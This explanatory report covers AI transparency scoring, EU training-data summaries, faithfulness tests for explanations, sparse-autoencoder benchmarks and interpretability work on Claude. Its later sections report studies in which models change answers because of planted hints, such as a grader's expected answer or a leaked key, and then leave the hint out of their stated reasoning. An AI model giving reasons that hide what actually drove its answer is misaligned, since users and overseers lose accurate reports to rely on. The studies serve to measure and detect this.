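Four of the companies in the 2025 edition were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, which alone pulled the mean down by more than eight points. Averaging the scores of companies that took part in both years gives a much smaller decline:

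| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 |
| The nine in both editions | about 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | about 56 | 54 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that writes its own report can disclose unpublished facts, and in 2025 such reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those written by the index team. Part of that gap reflects real differences between the companies, since those that wrote reports also averaged more points (4.6 against 3.5) on six indicators that depend on something the public can already see, such as a change log. A change in how the team gathered information also helps explain the rise in scores from 2023 to 2024. In 2023 the team searched for everything itself, but in 2024 it scored only companies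 that submitted reports, which contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

The indicators changed most. Nine are the same in both editions, 55 are new, and the team made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging older ones. It also raised the standard for several of them. A company could therefore have disclosed as much in 2025 as in 2024 and received a lower score.

Still, some companies did become less transparent. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta had published a technical report on Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Despite such losses, the last row of the table shows only a small change because IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. Companies also became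 less willing to take part. The share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The evidence supports a decline at several large developers, but the 17-point drop is a poor estimate of its size.

No later edition had appeared on that page by the end of July 2026, so the index does not yet cover the models that leading developers have released since.

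### Levels of transparency and openness checklists

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, scores the transparency of autonomous systems in levels from 0 (none) to 5 rather than with yes-or-no indicators. It has a separate scale for each audience, including users, the general public, accident investigators and expert witnesses in court. On the scale for users, documentation of how the system behaves belongs at the bottom, and a function that explains the system's latest action on request belongs higher up. The contract tool might reach a fairly high level for users and a low one for investigators, and a single total would not show that difference. The scale also mixes explainability with transparency, since it gives credit to a tool that can explain its own actions.

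Openness checklists cover what outsiders can obtain. The Model Openness Framework, for example, sorts models into three classes by which parts, such as weights, code and training data, the developer releases under open licenses. The European Open Source AI Index grades each part of a model as open, partly open or closed. These checklists are harder to satisfy with claims alone, because anyone can test the claims by trying to download the weights and run the code.

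They are less useful to a firm choosing between closed models, which all score poorly on them. Openness also differs from disclosure. In the 2025 transparency index, the five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones averaged 35. But Writer scored 72 with closed weights, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their weights and scored between 26 and 32.

### What the law requires

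Developers take part in these exercises voluntarily, but some disclosures are now compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The provider must fill in a template from the EU's AI Office, with sections on public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The firm would look first at the user data section, because a developer should disclose there whether it trains on what customers send.

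According to the London law firm Slaughter and May, the summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever it distributes the model, by the time the model enters the EU market. Open-source models are not exempt. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that providers who continue training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the Act's other duties on these providers involve confidential documents, so the public learns little from them.

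Article 13 of the same law deals more directly with explainability. It requires providers to make high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act sets no score for this. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A private firm's contract tool would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar tool that helps a judge interpret the law could.

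In the United States, the states have acted first. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to issue a report with each new frontier model. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns large developers' safety plans, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

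### Grades for training-data summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade the training content summaries that providers are legally required to publish. They divided the template for these summaries into small pieces of information and wrote 242 metrics. For example, the provider's name and contact details share one field in the template but count as two metrics.

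An assessor gives each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies this by a weight for the metric's importance. A partly sufficient answer with a weight of 4 earns 2 points out of 4. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. Both scores are converted to percentages and then to letter grades from A+ to F. The scores exclude metrics that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving the fields about it empty.

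Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but the eight transparency scores for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 average 86.3 percent, while its published overall score is 82.5 percent. The calculation may give more weight to longer sections. SmolLM3 would receive a B+ with either score, since another model received a B+ with 88 percent.

In January 2026 the researchers could find only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, at 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Phi-4 received 33.3 and 24.5 percent, a D and an F. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft stated in its document that it follows the laws on personal information. Bria 3.2, an image model, got a B+ and an A, but its developer reported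 training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A high grade can therefore mean that the developer had to disclose little.

These grades are also less independent than the scores in the transparency index. One person graded each summary, a second checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. They chose the weights themselves and had not yet tested the framework with copyright holders or other intended readers.

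The leading developers were absent from that first round. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries that followed the template, and suggested that they were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. The timing of later summaries supports this. In the week enforcement began, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) listed 39 summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin.

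The count has since risen to 80 summaries, of which the lab has graded 64. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, its running list, includes these grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
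| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In its August notes, the lab explains why usefulness in particular scored badly. Most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions they had used, so website owners could not check whether their pages were in the training data. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content. Google covered whole families of models in one document despite significant differences between them. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

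The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find. The list includes recent Granite models from IBM and two of Writer's Palmyra models, including Palmyra X5, the model for which Writer scored 72 points in the transparency index. IBM and Writer, the top two companies on the index, therefore appear to have published nothing that the lab can grade, while xAI, which tied for last on the index, has passing grades for Grok. IBM and Writer gave their information to the index team in a different format, so they may be just as open as their scores suggest. But a buyer would get a very different picture of them depending on which measure they used.

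### Whether a disclosure is true or useful

The main objection to these scores is that they count statements whether or not the statements are true or usable. The index team compares a company's answers with the indicators but does not audit its records, so a company could earn a point for a specific but false answer and none for honestly declining to answer. The grading of summaries has the same limit. Its "correctness" dimension is meant to cover accuracy, but assessors who haven't seen the training data can spot an answer in the wrong field more easily than a false one.

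Wan and colleagues accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". The 2025 indicator instead requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. Wan and colleagues also now count an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts are public, which lets outsiders check the claimed results. This requirement is the strongest part of their reply, but it covers only a few indicators, and IBM was the only company to meet the standard for its risk evaluations.

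Another change makes the objection harder to answer. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so the team now generally awards the point if the developer admits this and names whoever has the figure. This is fair to the developer, but it gives the same credit for admitting ignorance as for disclosing a number. The company Writer earned all five points for usage data in a year when no company published detailed figures on usage. It had told the team that it lacked key information from the businesses that deploy its models, so it probably earned some of those points by admitting what it didn't know.

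Wan and colleagues also defend the index as a way to change companies' behavior, and they point to the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The team gave companies example answers for the first time in 2025, and almost every answer from IBM followed their format. A shared format makes the reports easier to compare, and the public has gained information if IBM would not otherwise have published it. But a higher score can also partly reflect practice at answering the indicators.

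Neither score measures whether anyone acts on the disclosures. The usefulness grade is an expert's opinion of whether a copyright holder could use a summary. A better test would be to give the summary to copyright holders and see whether they can find out if their work is in the training data.

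## Testing explanations against what the model computed

A developer's disclosures can't tell the law firm why its model answered "yes" to one particular clause. The firm needs an explanation for that, and a bad explanation can look exactly like a good one. Suppose the tool reads this sentence in a lease, under the heading "Break Clause":

> The Tenant may end this Lease on 1 June 2028 by giving the Landlord six months' written notice.

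The tool answers "yes" and highlights the words "may end this Lease". The lawyer likes this explanation because she would have underlined the same words. An engineer then deletes those words and reruns the clause, and the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.93. When he restores them and deletes the heading "Break Clause" instead, the probability falls to 0.35. The model was relying mostly on the heading. The firm will eventually have a lease in which the only words under that heading are "Not used", and the tool may answer "yes" to that too.

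The highlight in this invented case was plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how well an explanation convinces a person, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what produced the output. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do their task. The firm can measure plausibility by asking its lawyers how convincing they find the explanation, and utility by checking their decisions, but it can only measure faithfulness by running tests on the model.

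Faithfulness is a legal matter for American lenders. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that one purpose of the rule is to discourage discrimination. If any convincing reason were acceptable, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and blame a short credit history.

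### Giving each word a share of the credit

Input attribution scores each word of the input (strictly, each token) by how much it contributed to the answer. A tool then highlights the words with the highest scores. Sun describes several ways to calculate these scores.

The simplest method is perturbation, in which software deletes or replaces one word at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the numbers that represent a word, which requires access to the model's weights. LIME makes many copies of the clause with different words missing and records the model's probability for each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from the words present, and uses each word's weight in that sum as its score.

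Shapley methods, which come from game theory, account for words whose effects depend on each other. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 when the clause contains both "may" and "end", 0.50 with only "end", 0.30 with only "may", and 0.20 with neither. Deleting "may" lowers the probability by 0.40, and deleting "end" lowers it by 0.60. These deletion scores add up to 1.00, although the two words together raised the probability by only 0.70. A word's Shapley score is its average contribution over every order in which the words could be added. "May" contributes 0.10 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added second, so it scores 0.25. "End" contributes 0.30 or 0.60, so it scores 0.45, and the two Shapley scores add up to 0.70. Ten words can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software has to estimate the average for longer texts.

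*Towards Transparent AI*, a survey by Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), reports that LIME's scores do not always add up in this way. It also describes a comparison of LIME with TransSHAP, a Shapley method adapted to language models, on the sentiment of tweets. Users slightly preferred LIME overall. Their preference measures plausibility, since users who see only the highlighted words can't tell which method is closer to the model's computation.

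Attention weights, the numbers a Transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, can be read directly without these calculations. Palikhe and colleagues warn that explanations based on attention alone can mislead.

### Scoring a highlight by removing words

Two common measures of a highlight's faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, date from a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. In the formulas that Shanklin and colleagues give, *p* is the probability of the model's original answer:

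comprehensiveness = p(whole clause) − p(clause without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole clause) − p(highlighted words alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing words the model relied on should make the probability fall a long way. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because keeping only the highlighted words should barely change the probability if they were enough for the answer. The invented results below are for two possible highlights in the same lease, this time without the heading. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.94 when it is given the whole sentence.

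| Highlight | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may end this Lease" | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| "six months' written notice" | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The first highlight is better on both measures. The firm could run this test itself if its provider returns log-probabilities. If not, it could send each version of the clause many times and count how often the answer is "yes".

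A highlight can also score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose the lease repeats the right in a second sentence: "The Tenant's right to end this Lease is personal to the Tenant." The words "may end this Lease" may still be enough for a "yes", which gives a sufficiency near zero. But the model can get the same answer from the second sentence when those words are removed, so comprehensiveness is also near zero. Both results are correct, because the words are enough for the answer but not necessary for it.

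The length of the highlight also affects the score. A tool that highlights the whole clause gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 but doesn't show the lawyer which words mattered, so a fair comparison uses highlights of equal length. Another option is to remove the top-ranked word, then the top two, then the top three, and average the fall in probability over all the steps. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve. Researchers first used it on images, where they removed small squares instead of words.

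None of these measures uses the size of the scores. A measure called infidelity does, by treating the scores as predictions. Software removes some words, adds up their scores to predict how far the probability will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Lower is better, but the result depends on which words the software removes. In the example with "may" and "end", the deletion scores of 0.40 and 0.60 exactly predict the effect of removing either word alone, while the Shapley scores are off by 0.15 each time. If the software removes both words at once, the Shapley scores exactly predict the fall of 0.70, and the deletion scores overshoot it by 0.30. Someone could therefore make either method look better by choosing which words to remove.

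### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these tests send the model damaged text. Lawyers don't write sentences like "The Tenant on 1 June 2028 by giving the Landlord six months' written notice", so the model will have seen few of them in training. When the probability of "yes" falls, the model may have needed the missing words, or it may handle broken sentences badly. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies that found this problem in evaluations of explanations.

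In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid testing a model on damaged examples unlike those it was trained on. They applied it to image classifiers. The evaluator uses an attribution method to rank the parts of every training example, removes the top-ranked share, say 30 percent, and trains a new model on what is left. Damaged examples are then the kind of input the new model was trained on. If it is much less accurate than a model trained on complete examples, the removed parts must have held useful information, which counts in favor of the attribution method.

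This test is expensive because comparing three attribution methods at five levels of removal requires training 15 new models. If each cost about $10 million to train, roughly what IBM's model in the transparency index cost, the comparison would cost $150 million. Customers of a closed model can't run the comparison at all.

Another problem is that ROAR tests whether a retrained model can replace the information in the removed words from elsewhere in the text, not whether the original model used those words. With the lease that states the tenant's right twice, a retrained model could learn to use the second sentence even if the original model relied on the first. This seems to me a more serious objection than the amount of computing ROAR requires, because more computing power would not fix it.

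A less demanding approach is to replace words instead of deleting them. "The Tenant may not end this Lease" is an ordinary sentence, so the model's response is easier to interpret. But the evaluator has to choose the replacement. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo designed a method for explaining credit refusals in which software swaps the refused applicant's details for those of an approved applicant. Their illustration used an approved applicant with favorable values on every factor. Almost anyone's income looks like a reason for refusal when compared with a very rich applicant's. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant who only just qualified, since a refusal notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short.

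### Breaking a model's activity into features

Even a faithful highlight doesn't show how the model got from the clause to the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern individual outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Much of that work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break the activity of a larger one into simpler pieces.

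At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers represents every token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe how the basic SAE untangles them:

1. The encoder turns the list, *x*, into a much longer list, *h*, using the formula h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁). ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in *h* is a feature, and a feature "fires" when its entry is above zero.
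2. The decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features: x̂ = W₂h + b₂.
3. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries in *h*, so it penalizes the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature. A feature that activates on "break option", "terminate early" and "end this Lease" might represent early termination.

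The oldest scores check how well the SAE does what it was trained to do. Sparsity is the number of features that fire on a typical token. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. A related score, loss recovered, puts the rebuilt list back into the language model and checks how much worse it gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

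H is the model's usual prediction error, H* is its error with the rebuilt list, and H₀ is its error when researchers replace the list with zeros. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.3 and H₀ is 8.0, the SAE has recovered (8.0 − 2.3)/(8.0 − 2.0), or 95 percent, of the lost performance.

An SAE can do well on all three scores and still explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an SAE with unlimited features could give every list its own feature. It would then rebuild each list perfectly from a single feature, like a dictionary with a separate entry for every sentence ever written. A more common fault is feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may fire on 95 percent of them but miss the rest because other features fire on those words instead, so a researcher who relied on its label would be wrong about the exceptions.

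Another test checks the labels given to features. A language model reads examples on which a feature fires and writes a label for it. It then uses the label to predict which new texts will make the feature fire, and the score is the share it gets right. A good score means that the label fits the feature, but the feature may still have no effect on what the model being studied writes.

Researchers test a feature by changing it and observing the model's output. In a test called RAVEL, they replace some of the features for Paris with those for Tokyo. If the features separate facts cleanly, the model should place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

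### How reliable the scores for features are

SAEBench combines eight measures, including RAVEL and the test of descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, which they trained on two small open-weight models. SAEs that scored better on the traditional measures did not reliably score better on the practical ones. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse on reconstruction for a given sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. On several tasks, simpler methods outperformed every SAE.

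Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's tests. Chanin had helped to create SAEBench, so this was not an outsider's attack. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random numbers that the software used. From the spread he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

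| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from one feature (the "sae-probes" version) | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Predicting from descriptions when features fire | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last test switches off the features most important to one of several simple classifiers, which might each detect a different profession. Only that classifier should get worse. But with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score, so a single run provides very little evidence.

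Targeted probe perturbation had a worse problem when Chanin switched off 500 features. Its scores fell as an SAE received more training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Another test, spurious correlation removal, had the same fault. It measures whether switching off features can stop a classifier from, say, guessing people's professions from their gender. Chanin also tried this test on artificial data with 16,384 known features, where he could calculate how good each SAE was. When he switched off many features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. He recommends against using either test to judge SAEs.

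The most reliable test was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version of the test. But it distinguished poorly between SAEs of similar design, the comparison researchers most often need to make. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven were traditional measures of reconstruction. On many of the other measures, the best-scoring variant changed with each round of training.

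### Reading and changing concepts inside Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published some of the most detailed results on commercial models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. To build their method, the Jacobian lens, they calculated how a small change in the model's activity at each layer affects the scores of all the tokens it might write, now or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction in the activity for each token in the vocabulary, without using an SAE. When the activity points strongly in the direction for "spider", the lens lists "spider" as a concept the model is ready to put into words.

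One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the "spider" part of the activity for the "ant" part and left the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

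A harder test used the same swap for several different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers.

Everything the lens can read accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, but activity that accounts for little of the variation can still have a large influence on the answer. In another set of 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the hidden concept into the part the lens could read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when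 the researchers kept the readable part fixed.

The readable concepts mattered much more for some tasks than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest concepts at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. But the models did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging the sentiment of a text. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much of Claude's behavior the lens explains.

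An experiment with eight short passages shows why researchers need to change a concept as well as detect it. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The concept was present in both tasks but affected only one answer. Likewise, seeing "termination" in the lens while the model reads a lease would not prove that this concept led to the "yes".

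Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method, in its basic form, finds only concepts that fit in one token, so it could miss "break clause". It finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and they can't tell whether nothing is there or the method misses it. They don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model's plans. The company ran these tests on its own models, which are no longer its newest. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the weights, but they can try the method on open-weight models, for which the team has put results online.

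### When the measures disagree

If all measures of faithfulness ranked explanations in the same order, it would not matter much which one the firm used. Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can disagree completely. In their constructed example, which I have rescaled to probabilities, the input has four parts and the model is certain of its answer when it sees them all. Three attribution methods each highlight two parts:

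| Highlighted parts | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each highlight in the example is the most faithful by one measure, and there is evidence that measures often disagree in this way. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compared measures on image classifiers. Measures that remove pixels step by step tended to rank explanations similarly to one another, as did measures that correlate attribution scores with the model's output. But across the full set of faithfulness measures, the ranks of one attribution method were about as scattered as random ones. Agreement among three measures of the same type may therefore mean very little. Measures can also disagree about explanations that models write themselves.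 In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results on about 48 percent of explanations in one set of questions.

Measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show a similar pattern. Chanin found that the measures agreed moderately when ranking very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For SAEs of similar design, the average was 0.08.

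One response is to test the measures themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a score called diagnosticity, the probability that a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. A measure that chose at random would score 0.5. Calculating diagnosticity requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is difficult without a measure that is already trusted. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2022 study avoided this problem by comparing explanations with random ones. That can expose a useless measure, but random explanations are easy to beat, and Chanin's results suggest that a measure can pass such a test and still fail to distinguish between two reasonable explanations.

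Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study that judged some of these measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", but they argue that the measures disagree mainly because they test different claims. Highlighting certain words could mean that the answer depends on them, that they are enough on their own to produce the answer, or that each contributed a certain amount. The right measure then depends on how people will use the explanation.

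In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit cards together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method uses Shapley scores, so it assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy card use, and a credit notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But the applicant could remove all 4 points by fixing either her short history or her card use. If the lender had recorded her card use wrongly, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it.

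Measuring what happens when one factor changes would solve that case but fail in another. A model might apply a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any blame. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law does not settle which method a lender should use.

I find their argument convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure different things, but it doesn't account for all the disagreement. When three rounds of training produce three different winners on the same test, the cause is noise, and clarifying the purpose of the explanation won't remove it. A vendor could also use the argument to justify picking the measure on which its product looks best, by finding a purpose to match afterwards.

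The firm can guard against both problems by choosing the measure before it sees any scores. Its lawyers will probably read a highlight as the words that decided the answer, so comprehensiveness is the natural choice. To measure it, the firm should replace the highlighted words with ordinary text rather than leave gaps. It should also score random highlights of the same length on the same clauses. If replacing the tool's highlights lowers the probability of the answer by 0.30 on average and replacing random ones lowers it by 0.25, the tool's highlights are little better than chance, even if they look sensible to the lawyers.

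## Testing the reasons a model writes out

Most users see a few sentences of reasons instead of highlights, because a language model can write reasons for any answer. The contract tool might add below its "yes" that the lease gives the tenant a dated right to leave on six months' notice. Sun treats this kind of justification as a different form of explanation from a chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers.

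Both are outputs of the model, just like the "yes", and the software doesn't compare them with the calculation behind the answer. The model learned from the writing of people who usually justify their reading of a lease by its wording, so it may write reasons about the wording even when it relied on the heading "Break Clause". The tests for highlights can't score these reasons directly, since they may involve things that aren't in the clause, such as a rule of contract law. Researchers have developed separate tests for them.

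### Planting a hint

One common test adds something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then checks whether the model's written reasons mention it. The firm could run 200 clauses through the tool, then run them again with a line in each prompt saying that the senior partner favors the opposite of the tool's first answer. Suppose the tool switches to the partner's answer on 60 clauses. The added line probably caused those switches, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If 24 of the 60 chains of thought mention the line, the mention rate is 40 percent. The rate excludes the other 140 clauses because the line had no visible effect on them.

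Anthropic ran this test on multiple-choice questions, with six types of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, mentioned it 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends the test to 12 open-weight models, some released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint.

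| Hint in the prompt | Times it changed the answer | Share of those that credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

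The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It left no wording for a grader to look for, so the rates exclude it.

The average over the other five hints was 69.7 percent. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash scored lowest, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale highest, at 89.9 percent. Larger models did not reliably score better. The chains of thought were most likely to leave out an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. These are the hints a law firm is most likely to give by accident, for example when a lawyer pastes a partner's email into the prompt.

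The rates also depend on the wording of the hints and on the grader. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of a mention, and possible updates to the model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

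Graders can disagree about identical transcripts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion study, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent, keywords combined with a panel of three models gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7 percent. The disagreement was largest for the hint that gave a professor's opinion, where the keywords and panel gave 97.3 percent and Sonnet gave 53.9 percent. A model might write that the professor favors C and that it will work the problem out independently, then answer C. A keyword search counts this as a mention of the hint, but a grader that checks whether the answer depended on the hint may not count it. Young did not have people label the cases, so it is unclear which grader was closest to the truth.

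Some of the switched answers may also be coincidences. A model that is unsure of an answer can change it after any edit to the prompt, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the data can't separate these cases from real influence. The firm could separate them by running both versions of each clause twenty times and keeping only the clauses where the hint clearly changes how often the model gives each answer.

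Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A lawyer who reads only the final answer, or the summary that some providers show instead of the chain of thought, could miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions.

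### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

A different kind of test checks whether the model uses its chain of thought at all. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changed too. Suppose the firm asks whether a tenant who gave notice on 10 January 2028 can leave on 1 June, and the tool writes:

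1. The lease lets the tenant leave on 1 June 2028.
2. The tenant must give six months' notice, so the deadline was 1 December 2027.
3. The tenant gave notice on 10 January 2028, which was too late.

The tool then answers "no". In the truncation test, an engineer cuts the text after step 1 and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still answers "no", it did not need to write out steps 2 and 3. In the inserted-error test, the engineer changes step 2 to three months' notice and a deadline of 1 March 2028, deletes step 3, and lets the model continue. A model that follows its own text should now conclude that the notice was on time. If the answer is still "no", the written steps did not determine it. The score in both tests is the share of questions on which the answer changes.

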